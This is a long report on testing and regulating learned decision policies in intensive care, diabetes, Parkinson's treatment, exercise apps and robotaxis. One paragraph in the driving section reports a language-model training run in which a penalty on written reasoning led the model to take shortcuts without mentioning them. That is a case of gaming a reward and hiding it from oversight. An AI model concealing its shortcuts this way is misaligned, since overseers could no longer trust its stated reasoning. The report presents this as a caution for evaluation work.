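Half of the clinicians "negotiated" with the system by taking its advice on one drug but not the other, or by changing or delaying the dose. Seven ignored the advice, three accepted or rejected each recommendation in full, and two always followed at least part of it. Sivaraman and colleagues regard negotiation as the closest to appropriate use because it lets clinicians apply what they know about the patient. But the policy's estimated value assumes that clinicians follow it in full, so the estimate is of little use for judging the partly accepted treatments that patients would actually get.

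A larger experiment also found that simple explanations added little. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, had 86 intensive care doctors prescribe for 16 patients each. Seeing the AI's dose changed fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour compared with seeing no advice, and seeing it with a ranking of the most important measurements changed them by 85. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were didn't predict how closely they followed the explained advice, so users' opinions of an explanation are a poor test of its effect. The experiment measured only the advice's influence on prescriptions, and it is not known whether the new doses were better.

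*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) was a more realistic test of whether doctors would stop dangerous advice. Thirty-eight doctors each treated six patients in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. The researchers wrote the "AI" advice themselves and made two of the six recommendations unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses.

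Doctors said they would stop 29% of the safe recommendations and 83% of the 76 unsafe ones, leaving about 13 unsafe recommendations that they would not have stopped themselves. The paper's headline figure of 92% also counts unsafe recommendations for which the doctor asked for a senior opinion. A nurse following a script also tried to persuade doctors to let unsafe advice through, and two junior doctors changed their minds.

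Blocking safe advice matters too, because most of a good policy's advice should be safe. If one recommendation in 1,000 were dangerous and the same rates applied, doctors would stop about 350 safe recommendations for every dangerous one. The rates would probably change, since doctors who rarely saw bad advice might become less suspicious and let more of the dangerous advice through.

The screen in the simulated ward showed four explanations at once: how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, the predicted effect on short-term mortality, the five most important measurements, and the three most influential training examples. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 of the same 38 doctors looked. Their gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases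 and 704 times in safe ones. For a typical explanation, the averages were 94 and 75, but the group was so small that this difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have recognised most of the bad advice from their own knowledge, with little help from the explanations.

Other kinds of information may help doctors more than a justification for a dose. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds with 25 doctors, including unusual features of the case, predicted risks and what other clinicians had done. In one case, 12 of the 19 doctors whose display mentioned diuretics considered giving them, and nine of those 12 did. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. Mentioning diuretics was enough to prompt doctors to consider them, whatever the display indicated about their merits, so a display like this could promote a bad option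 as easily as a good one.

For another patient, the display flagged a history of heart valve disease. Four of the five doctors who saw it looked for further evidence, decided that the problem had resolved and concluded that the patient could tolerate more fluid, the opposite of what the system favoured. The display improved their inquiry without determining its result. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians who discussed a sepsis case were more open to AI for complex later decisions than for routine first steps. Those later decisions often have the fewest similar patients in the records.

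### Driving models that write out their reasoning

Explanations of a driverless car's decisions mainly serve engineers and investigators, because nobody in the car reads one before it brakes. These explanations usually start with structured intermediate outputs, such as the objects the car detected, the paths it predicted for them and the path it chose. Suppose a car hits a cyclist. If the log shows that the car never detected the cyclist, the fault lies in perception. If the car detected the cyclist but predicted that he would stop, the fault lies in prediction. If it predicted the collision and drove on, engineers should examine the policy, its reward and the safety check.

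This is one reason Waymo objects to a single network that runs from pixels to steering. But intermediate outputs are a faithful record only if the driving policy uses them. Some networks also pass other information directly from the cameras to the planner, in which case the boxes around road users may have little effect on the decision. Engineers can test for this by deleting a cyclist from the intermediate output and running the scene again. If the path stays the same, the planner is either ignoring the cyclist or getting the information another way.

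Some recent models also output their reasoning as text. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, released in 2025, takes in camera video and produces a short account of what the car should do and why, along with a path. NVIDIA trained it on examples that link each driving decision to its causes in the scene, then used reinforcement learning to reward good reasoning, as judged by a larger model, and agreement between the text and the path. According to NVIDIA, the reinforcement learning improved the reasoning score by 45% and the agreement by 37%.

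Such text is much easier to search than a network's internal numbers. An engineer could look for every drive in which the car slowed for a pedestrian who wasn't there. But text can agree with the car's path and still be unfaithful, because it gives the wrong cause. Suppose the car slows because the brake lights ahead come on, and the text gives a cyclist at the roadside as the reason. The text would pass a check for agreement, but on another day, with the same cyclist and no brake lights, the car might not slow down.

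Engineers can test a driving model's written reasoning, such as "slow for the cyclist", in two ways. They can remove the cyclist from a simulated scene and check whether the car still slows. They can also change the text to "continue" before the model produces its path and check whether the path changes. If it doesn't, the text had little to do with the choice. If it does, the text can influence the path but may not mention every cause.

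Rewarding a model for its written reasoning can make that reasoning less trustworthy. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This was a general language model, not a driving policy, and Alpamayo-R1 was trained with different rewards, but a driving model could similarly learn to write the reasons its judge prefers while choosing its path on other grounds. Investigators should therefore treat the written reasons as a lead to check against the sensor log and a rerun of the scene.

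### Explaining a network or replacing it

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes settings instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She points out that a separate explanation can't match the original model perfectly, because then it could replace the model. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which. She also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful measurements such as age or blood pressure.

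By her argument, a tree from VIPER describes every decision exactly if it is itself the policy, though it may perform worse than the network. If the tree only explains decisions the network makes, its explanations would be wrong in 100 of the 1,000 cases in the invented sepsis example, including the patients whose blood pressure was falling fast.

The main reply is that performance in a proper test matters more than an explanation. The philosopher Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current methods can't reliably explain individual decisions and that thorough validation is a better safeguard. Many clinicians also want evidence from proper tests. The 86 doctors in the experiment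 rated evidence from randomised trials as more important to their use of an AI system than observational evidence (3.33 compared with 3.01 out of 5).

Rudin's case is currently stronger for sepsis. London's argument assumes that someone has tested the treatment, but the only evidence for most sepsis policies is unreliable estimates from old records. Those estimates can't establish that a network would save more patients than a readable policy, so developers who choose the network give up clarity for an unproven benefit. Doctors can review each of the few states in which Lee and colleagues' diuretic policy departs from usual practice.

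For driving, a readable safety check and structured outputs are more realistic aims, because no one can write a short, readable policy that works directly on camera images, and developers can test a network over millions of simulated and real miles. But test results don't remove the need for explanations in either field. A trial gives an average result for the patients who took part, so a doctor whose patient has a condition the trial excluded still has to find out whether the policy took it into account.

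## Testing with patients and on public roads

Old records, simulators and explanations can justify trying a policy on real patients or public roads, but they can't replace the trial. Developers usually test in stages. The policy first runs silently while people make the decisions, then gives advice that a person approves, then faces a controlled trial, and finally goes into limited release. Most medical policies have been tested only on old records, while robotaxis already carry paying passengers.

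### What each stage can reveal

In silent running, the policy receives live data and makes recommendations that nobody acts on. This exposes faults that cannot be seen in cleaned historical records, such as laboratory results that arrive after the decision they should inform. Developers can also check for extreme doses. A thousand sepsis patients would generate up to 18,000 recommendations, and if none exceeded the hospital's dose limit, the 3/n rule would put the rate of such errors below about 1 in 6,000. That limit is probably too low, because it treats the recommendations as independent when up to 18 of them concern the same patient.

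During silent running, doctors still choose the treatment. If the policy would have withheld fluid at noon but the doctors gave it, the patient the policy assesses at 4 pm has already had the fluid. Silent running therefore can't show how patients would fare under the policy, or how the policy would handle the situations its own doses lead to. The OVISS policy, for example, would have started vasopressin in far more patients than doctors did. Running it silently in a hospital would measure that disagreement again without showing whether the policy or the doctors were right.

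Testing a policy whose recommendations need a clinician's approval affects treatment, so it can show whether clinicians understand and follow the recommendations. Patients' outcomes then depend on both the policy and the clinician. For example, if clinicians reject the worst tenth of the recommendations, patients will do better than they would have under the policy alone. The equivalent on public roads is testing a car with a safety driver who can take over.

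A controlled trial assigns patients at random to the policy or to usual care, so only chance can put most of the sickest patients in one group. This removes the confounding that affects studies of old records. However, a doctor who treats both groups may apply ideas from the policy to the control patients, which shrinks the measured difference between the groups. Researchers can randomise whole wards instead, but this requires more patients.

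A limited release covers more people and more ordinary conditions than a small trial, and it can reveal faults that affect many vehicles at once. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes a malfunction in Wuhan, China, that left at least 100 robotaxis stopped in the middle of the road. A trial with five cars could have revealed the fault but not its effect on a city's traffic. However, a release has no randomised control group, so evaluators have to find a fair comparison afterwards.

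### Three small trials of policies learned from records

Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 offline learning studies published between 2016 and 2026. Only three had tested a policy in a prospective human trial. Two others used simulated patients, and the rest used only old records. The three trials treated 36 patients in total, none for sepsis, and no trial randomly assigned patients to a control group. The review covers policies learned from records, so it leaves out trials in which the program learned during the trial itself.

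The most thorough of the three, *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), concerned insulin for type 2 diabetes. The researchers trained a neural network to predict patients' glucose from the records of 12,981 people treated in Shanghai hospitals. They then trained the dosing policy on this simulated patient, penalising doses that differed from the doctors'.

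The researchers then moved towards testing with patients in stages, first asking a panel of three specialists to set reference doses for 40 past patients. The policy's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for doctors with four to seven years' experience and 0.95 for senior doctors. At an outside hospital, a panel that didn't know which plan was which preferred the policy's plan to the treating doctor's about 65% of the time.

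Next, the hospital built the system into its prescribing software, and doctors at the bedside judged 40 of its plans. When they repeated the review at least two weeks later, they adopted 77.5% of the plans, clearly more than the first time. Wang and colleagues interpret this as growing trust. Trust makes a system easier to introduce, but doctors can come to trust a system even if its doses are wrong.

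The trial involved 16 inpatients for up to five days in 2022. A doctor confirmed the doses twice a day and could reject any of them. Doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. Average glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last 24. Time within the target range, 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L, rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, while time below it stayed at just over 1%.

Those are good results, but the patients had entered hospital to get their glucose under control, ate standard hospital meals and would have received insulin from their doctors anyway. To calculate the sample size, Wang and colleagues assumed that glucose falls by 2.5 mmol/L, from about 11, when clinicians adjust the insulin, and it fell by the same amount under the policy. The trial shows that a hospital can use the system for a few days without obvious harm, but there is no sign that it works better than ordinary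 care. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, but with only 16 patients the true rate could still be as high as 17%.

In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested a learned stimulation policy on four people with electrodes implanted in their brains. At the time, US-approved stimulators delivered only pulses of constant strength, which drained the battery and could cause side effects. The policy adjusted the strength every two seconds in response to a brain rhythm that strengthens when Parkinson's disease is poorly controlled.

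The reward fell by 1 whenever the rhythm exceeded a threshold, and by up to 0.3 depending on the strength of the stimulation. In a single step, going from half to full strength lowers the reward by 0.15, so it is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of exceeding the threshold by more than 15 percentage points.

This study allowed some exploration on patients. In the early visits, a controller chose the strength at random, above a minimum set for the patients' safety and comfort. Clinicians supervised every session, each lasting only 5 to 20 minutes. Between monthly visits, the researchers retrained the policies on each patient's accumulated data and used a learned model of that patient to choose which policies to try next. They could therefore compare off-policy estimates with actual results, which sepsis researchers can't do. The patient model generally ranked the policies more accurately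 than importance sampling did.

The policies used 20% to 55% less stimulation energy than constant stimulation, and most measures of symptoms showed no significant difference. A small study can easily miss a real difference, so this result is too weak to support Gao and colleagues' conclusion that the policies controlled symptoms no worse. The four patients spent a total of about 15 hours under learned policies, which is little evidence of how the policies would perform over months of use at home.

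The third trial, reported in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), tested an app for men with incontinence after prostate surgery. The app used Q-learning with decision trees to adjust pelvic floor exercises, drinking and toilet schedules. It kept every change within preset limits and passed uncertain cases to a clinician. Over three months, the median number of daily leaks among 16 men fell from seven to four.

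The researchers say this kind of incontinence typically lasts 3 to 12 months, so some of the men would have improved without the app. The paper is also unclear about whether the system explored on patients, which a patient would want to know before joining such a trial. It says that the system learned entirely from past data without exploring on patients, but also that the system occasionally tried an option other than the one that looked best.

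### Comparing an insulin system with senior doctors

Some of the same Shanghai researchers also ran a randomised trial with a control group, which allowed a comparison with doctors. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, assigned 149 inpatients at three hospitals to a computer system that recommended insulin doses or to doctors with more than ten years' experience in the specialty. Over five days, glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the doctors.

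The researchers had decided in advance that the system would count as no worse if they could rule out a deficit of 6 percentage points or more. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better, so the system counted as no worse. Ruling out a loss specified in advance supports that conclusion much more strongly than Gao and colleagues' lack of a significant difference does, but it doesn't show that the system was better.

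However, Ying and colleagues never call their system reinforcement learning, and *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, an October 2026 review of randomised trials, describes it as machine learning. It would therefore be wrong to count this as a success for reinforcement learning. The review also warns that "AI-assisted" covers a wide range of methods.

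Doctors adopted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations, so the results mostly reflect the system's own doses. They also provide little evidence of whether doctors would catch a dangerous dose. If one in 1,000 recommendations were dangerous, there would be a 47% chance of seeing none in 760.

Sepsis policies are still at an earlier stage of testing. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a June 2026 review of sepsis treatment, lists prospective evaluation among the steps that policies like the AI Clinician still need before deployment.

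### Learning online from Fitbit users

Researchers have let programs learn by trial and error on people when the worst available action is fairly harmless. Several mobile-health trials, including HeartSteps and DIAMANTE, used reinforcement learning to encourage physical activity, usually with tens or hundreds of participants. The much larger PEARL trial enrolled 13,463 American Fitbit users for 60 days in 2024 (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*). One group received no messages. The other three received one message a day, chosen at random in one group, by fixed rules based on a survey in another, and by a program that learned from participants' responses in the third.

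The program chose among 12 actions, each combining one of six message themes, such as planning or social support, with one of two times of day. Its reward was the change in a person's step count over the next 24 hours compared with their usual count. Some choices were random, so the program kept trying messages other than the one that looked best. A poor choice meant an unhelpful notification, which participants could dismiss or turn off, unlike a random dose of vasopressor.

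The algorithm was also much simpler than deep Q-learning. It was a contextual bandit, which chooses each action without considering how today's message might change tomorrow's situation, so its discount factor is effectively zero. It used decision trees instead of a neural network to predict the reward for each action, and it had no chain of future estimates in which errors could build up.

A simple learning program is easier to supervise. The PEARL team retrained its prediction model only once a week, using data from all participants, and tested each new version on held-out data before releasing it. The program also chose each action with a known probability, and the team used these probabilities to reweight past results when estimating how well a new policy would perform. Analysts using hospital records instead have to estimate how likely a doctor was to choose each dose.

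Reproducing such a trial is still difficult. To reconstruct it exactly, another team would need every message, the probability of sending it and each week's model. If the team repeated the trial with new participants, the program would learn a different policy because they would respond differently. Such a trial therefore tests the learning procedure more than any one policy. Participants also influence one another through the shared model, and the researchers warn that this may make some of their results look more certain than they are.

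The table gives the learning group's extra daily steps compared with each of the other groups, after allowing for how much people walked before the trial:

| Comparison group | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 | 210 |
| Random messages | 218 | 147 |
| Messages chosen by fixed rules | 238 | 135 |

All three differences were statistically significant in the first month, but in the second month only the learning group's difference from the no-message group was. That comparison was not one of the four main comparisons listed in the researchers' methods. Those four all concerned the second month, and none was significant. The researchers registered the trial only after it had taken place, so outsiders can't check the list against an earlier public record.

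Only 7,711 participants, or 57%, had usable data and met the entry criteria, and 86% of those were women. The results suggest a modest early benefit from learning, but they are weak evidence that learning still beats random messages after two months.

### What a trial report should contain

CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, is one of two guidelines for reporting this kind of work. It extends the standard checklist for randomised trials. Researchers should state which version of the system they tested, how staff collected and entered its inputs, what happened when data were missing or poor, and how its output affected decisions. They should also analyse errors and state whether others can obtain the code.

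DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline from 2022, is for small early studies in which clinicians use a system on real patients. It emphasizes the people using the system. Researchers should report how they trained the users, how closely the users followed the system's advice, what went wrong, and whether anyone changed the system during the study.

Wang and colleagues supplied a CONSORT-AI checklist, identified their system as version 1.0 and reported how often doctors followed its advice. Naming a version is harder when a program learns during the trial. PEARL's participants received messages from a series of weekly models, so a useful report has to describe the initial model, the update schedule and the rules for updating.

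Both guidelines apply to AI in general, so a report could follow them and still omit details that matter for reinforcement learning, such as how many training runs the developers tried before choosing one, or how much the policy changes when they adjust the reward. Readers need these details to judge whether another hospital could get the same policy by repeating the training.

### Choosing human drivers to compare with robotaxis

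There is far more evidence from public roads. Waymo reported in August 2026 that its cars had driven more than 200 million miles fully autonomously. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, found that they had far fewer crashes than human drivers. Engadget reports the reduction as roughly 65%, while an opinion article in Streetsblog reports 68% for crashes serious enough to require a police report. Waymo's own statistics show a 94% reduction in crashes with serious injuries.

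These percentages depend on which human drivers are used for comparison. A robotaxi that works mainly on city streets meets more junctions, cyclists and parked cars per mile than the average American car, which covers many of its miles on quieter roads. Analysts therefore try to match the city, the type of road and the type of vehicle. They also have to count the same kinds of crash, because a company may record even minor scrapes that many drivers would never report.

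Suppose a fleet has one reportable crash per million miles. The human rates below are invented:

| Human drivers in the comparison | Crashes per million miles | Fleet's apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All roads in the country, police reports only | 2 | 50% |
| The same city's streets, police reports only | 3 | 67% |
| The same streets, with an estimate of unreported crashes | 5 | 80% |

The second comparison is fairer than the first because the driving is more similar. The third is fair only if the fleet's count also includes the kind of crashes people usually don't report. Otherwise, the adjustment makes the fleet look safer than it is.

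Injury rates are also hard to compare because a human-driven car always has at least one person in it, while a robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger is empty. Even if both drove equally well, the robotaxi would injure fewer of its own occupants per mile. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't come from better driving decisions. Comparing all crashes of a given severity, or only injuries to people outside the car, gives a better idea of how well the robotaxi drives.

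Tesla's record looks worse. Its robotaxis had more crashes than human drivers during their rollout in Austin, Texas, according to Engadget. An early rollout covers relatively few miles, so chance could play a large part. For example, if human drivers would average three crashes over the same distance, an equally safe fleet would have six or more about 8% of the time. Still, Waymo's record doesn't show that Tesla's robotaxis are safe, because the two companies use different sensors and software.

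### Why 200 million miles can settle injuries but not deaths

The amount of evidence depends more on the number of events than on the number of miles. At the 2013 rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about 154 reported injuries in 200 million miles. If a fleet had 50 over the same distance, the estimated reduction would be 68%, with a 95% confidence interval, accounting only for chance, of about 57% to 76%. The comparison might still be unfair for the reasons above, but more driving would add little certainty about whether the fleet had fewer injuries.

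Crashes with serious injuries are rarer, so the range is wider. Suppose matched human drivers would have had 50 such crashes and the fleet had three. That is a 94% reduction, with a 95% range of about 82% to 99%. A reduction that large is convincing even with so few events.

Two hundred million miles is too few to show that a fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers. At the 2025 American rate, human drivers would have about 2.2 deaths over that distance. A fleet exactly as safe as they are would have an 11% chance of no deaths, so even a record of no deaths would not meet the usual standard of statistical significance. If the fleet had one death, its true rate could be anywhere from about a hundredth of the human rate to two and a half times it.

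A fleet with so few serious injuries probably causes fewer deaths too, but the injury figures aren't enough to confirm it. A rare but deadly fault, such as failing to recognise a person lying in the road, would barely change those figures. Many of the 200 million miles were also driven on older software.

### Injured test drivers and blocked ambulances

Safety drivers are there to protect the public while a car is learning or being tested, but they can get hurt themselves. According to Engadget, TechCrunch reported in September 2026 that dozens of test drivers at Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had been injured in 2025, based on records from OSHA, the American workplace safety agency. The injuries included sprains and whiplash, and often happened when the car braked suddenly for debris that wasn't there. Zoox contractors also described software shutdowns that stopped the car abruptly.

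The injury count is probably incomplete, because OSHA requires employers to report only some injuries. Without the test drivers' total hours or miles, nobody can calculate an injury rate or compare it with the rate in other driving jobs. The injuries still show a weakness in human supervision, because a safety driver can take the wheel if the car drifts out of its lane but can't react in time to prevent a sudden jolt from the brakes.

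Many such injuries would never appear in a comparison of crashes, because the car hit nothing. Crash figures can even favour a policy that causes these injuries, since braking hard at every unclear object may avoid a few collisions while hurting occupants and surprising the driver behind. Developers should therefore count hard stops and injuries without a collision alongside crashes, and report the miles driven with a safety driver.

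Crash counts also leave out harm to people who never come near the car. Streetsblog points to robotaxis that block cycle lanes or pass school buses, and says the US road safety agency, NHTSA, warned in July 2026 of a pattern of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. If a stationary robotaxi delays an ambulance by three minutes, the patient may die even though no crash is recorded. Linking such delays to patients' outcomes would require ambulance and hospital records, which car companies don't have.

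### Crash records describe whole vehicles

None of these figures isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Waymo combines cameras, radar and lidar with detailed maps, a driving model trained partly on human driving, and a separate safety layer that can reject the model's plans. Reinforcement learning contributes to both the driving model and the safety layer. Waymo also chooses where its cars operate. If its cars crash less often than human drivers do, any of these could be the reason. Reinforcement learning could have made some decisions worse while the sensors and the safety layer compensated.

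A company could measure the effect by training one version of the driving system with reinforcement learning and another without it, then assigning them to cars at random. Both versions would need to pass the same safety tests first. If one version had one crash per million miles and the other had 20% fewer, each would have to cover about 350 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

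Hard braking and near misses are more frequent than crashes, so counting them would allow an earlier comparison, provided they predict crashes equally well for both versions. Simulation is faster still. Waymo says its automated critic examines millions of road miles a week, along with tens of billions of simulated ones. A comparison in simulation could isolate the effect of the training method, but the result would apply to real roads only to the extent that simulated traffic behaves like real traffic.

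## Getting approval, watching the system in use and changing it

A trial or crash record describes the version of a policy that people tested. Regulators have to decide whether that evidence justifies letting others use the policy, and what the developer must do before changing it. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews many medical products before sale. No US federal agency approves driving software in advance, and authorities have often acted only after a fault appeared on the road.

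### When advice counts as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates treatment software as a medical device unless it meets four legal conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued in its current form on January 29, explains how the agency interprets them:

1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, signals from tests or sensors, or patterns of repeated measurements.
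2. It displays or analyses ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single test result.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for the advice, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

A sepsis policy like the AI Clinician would fail the fourth condition, because the FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time for such a review when a decision is urgent and critical. It would probably fail the first too, since the FDA counts hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings as a pattern. The FDA lists software that raises an alarm for sepsis as an example of a device. By contrast, software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several suitable intravenous fluids can be exempt.

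The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This does little for sepsis software, because doctors disagree about the dose. Lee and colleagues' diuretic policy comes closer to an exemption, because it makes only one decision a day, which gives a doctor time to review it.

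The fourth condition is the FDA's main demand for interpretability. The agency recommends giving clinicians a plain-language account of the method, the training data and the validation results, and telling them if any patient information is missing. In one of its examples, breast-screening software trained on 100,000 cases still counts as a device, partly because doctors can't see which variables influenced its advice. *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products*, a law firm commentary published by Mondaq, notes that the FDA applies this test whether or not the advice comes from AI.

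However, the guidance includes no experimental test of whether the variables shown to a doctor produced the recommendation, so a developer could supply a clear explanation that isn't faithful. Because a sepsis policy would count as a device anyway, the FDA's review of the evidence matters more than the doctor's review of the explanation.

The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices from design to retirement, published in January 2025, is still a draft. On October 1, 2026, the agency listed finishing it among its top priorities for the next 12 months, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

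### Agreeing changes to a dosing policy in advance

Device makers generally need a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, they can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the device and, if the FDA authorises it, make the planned changes without another review. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely effects.

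Suppose the FDA has authorised a policy that advises clinicians on fluid and vasopressor doses for adults with sepsis in intensive care. The agency has published no example of this kind, but its hypothetical cases for other devices suggest how it would treat various changes:

| Change | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on newer records, with the same inputs, doses and reward | Agree in advance | Improves performance for the same patients and purpose |
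| Accept readings from another make of blood-pressure monitor | Agree in advance | Same kind of input, if the monitor meets limits in the plan |
| Retrain for patients with kidney disease at particular hospitals | Agree in advance | Same overall population, if the plan sets the tests |
| Replace the survival reward with one for organ function | New review | Changes what the policy is trying to achieve |
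| Add a third drug or a higher maximum dose | New review | Introduces risks that the original tests didn't cover |
| Treat children | New review | Extends use to a different population |
| Send doses straight to a pump | New review | Removes the clinician's approval |

The closest official example is software that recommends ventilator settings. The FDA imagines a maker retraining it for patients with a particular condition, using data from individual hospitals. The maker needs no new review if patients' outcomes and the rate of adverse events meet limits set in the plan. But the maker does need one if it can't use the reference standard named in the plan and substitutes another, even though the FDA had agreed to the retraining itself.

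The FDA's 2024 edition of the guidance recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the version it replaces. Comparing it only with the version it replaces could let performance decline gradually. If each update may score up to 2 points worse than the previous version, five updates could all pass and leave the device 10 points worse than the one the FDA reviewed.

Old records may not allow a precise enough estimate of mortality for a retrained policy to pass. Suppose the plan requires the maker to rule out a 2-percentage-point rise in mortality from 20%. If the new version's estimate has an effective sample size of 550, its margin of error is about ±3.3 points, so the new version would usually fail even if it were exactly as safe as the old one. A maker that can't get better evidence from records would need to plan a prospective study for each update, or make fewer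 updates.

The FDA says that if a version fails and the maker can't resolve the problem, the maker should record the failure and not release that version. For reinforcement learning, a sensible plan would also set in advance the number of training runs and the rule for choosing among them, so that a policy can't pass just because of a lucky random seed.

### Duties in the European Union

An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Duties for the high-risk uses that the Act lists individually now start on December 2, 2027. Duties for AI in medical devices and other products already covered by EU safety laws start on August 2, 2028. Existing medical-device law continues to apply in the meantime.

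The Act partly addresses all three concerns. For safety, providers must manage risks, test accuracy and robustness, and monitor the system after release. For interpretability, they must give users enough information to interpret the system's output, and design it so that people can oversee and override it. For reproducibility, technical documentation and automatic logs help outsiders reconstruct what happened, but they don't guarantee that a second training run would produce the same policy.

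The Act also allows for systems that keep learning. Providers must reduce the risk that biased outputs are used in later training. Changes assessed in advance don't require a new assessment, much as under an FDA plan. For cars, the Act leaves most of the detail to the EU's separate vehicle-approval laws.

### Building a safety case for a car

Driving developers often organise their evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For example, to support the claim that a car won't enter a closed construction zone, a developer might argue that:

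- The car detects cones, signs and barriers in all the conditions it may drive in, based on recorded scenes and track tests.
- Given correct detections, the policy stays out of the closed lane, based on closed-loop simulation.
- A separate check rejects any path into the closed lane, based on tests in which engineers deliberately give it bad paths.
- Staff will notice failures and stop the cars if necessary, based on monitoring records and drills.

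This structure exposes assumptions that an overall crash rate would hide. If the policy and the check each miss 1% of closures and their errors are independent, a car would enter one closed zone in 10,000. If both rely on the same faulty detections, it could enter one in 100.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address. Koopman led its drafting. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes for developers to consider, but doesn't prescribe a technology or a maximum crash rate. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken while the vehicle is in use that can show a claim in the safety case is false. For instance, if a car enters a closed zone, the developer has to revisit the safety case even if nobody is hurt.

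ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, a camera may work as designed and still fail to distinguish smoke from fog, or a policy may never have learned what a half-closed ramp means. Developers using the standard reduce the danger from situations like these that they know about and search for ones they haven't thought of. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers hardware and software malfunctions.

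ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies these ideas to AI in road vehicles. It covers how developers set safety requirements for a learned component, choose and check its data, test it and monitor it in use. All three standards are voluntary, and none of them supplies the missing evidence about rare events.

### International and American rules for driverless cars

A UN regulation on automated lane keeping has been in force since 2021, but it covers only a narrow kind of automated driving. In January 2026, a UN working group approved a draft covering automated driving systems in general. It would require a safety case, tests, reports from vehicles in use, and an audit of how the company manages safety. The UN's vehicle regulation forum planned to vote on the draft in June 2026. New UN regulations usually take effect at least six months after adoption, so even if the draft passed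 then, the rules would not apply until about January 2027.

American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights but not how well software drives. In July 2026, NHTSA said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles, according to Streetsblog. Until it finishes them, the agency relies heavily on investigations and recalls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car's launch in Austin.

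The Streetsblog opinion article argues that the new standards should test unusual situations, such as a police officer waving cars through a red light. It also says regulators should know which actions remote staff can authorise, how the company records them and how quickly it can withdraw that authority. These are good proposals because crash counts can miss failures in these areas.

States can act sooner through the permits they issue. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, for example, can restrict where a company operates without waiting for a federal standard.

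### Why developers freeze a policy between releases

A one-time approval is not enough for a policy that keeps learning, because the policy soon differs from the one the regulator reviewed. Suppose a hospital's policy retrains itself every week, and each update has a 1% chance of adding a serious fault that its automatic tests miss. Over a year, the chance of at least one such fault is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%.

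The policy also changes the data it learns from. If clinicians follow its advice for 950 of 1,000 similar patients, only 50 receive a different treatment, probably because a clinician noticed something unusual about them. The next version then has less evidence about the alternatives than the first one had, so a mistaken recommendation can become harder to correct as more clinicians follow it.

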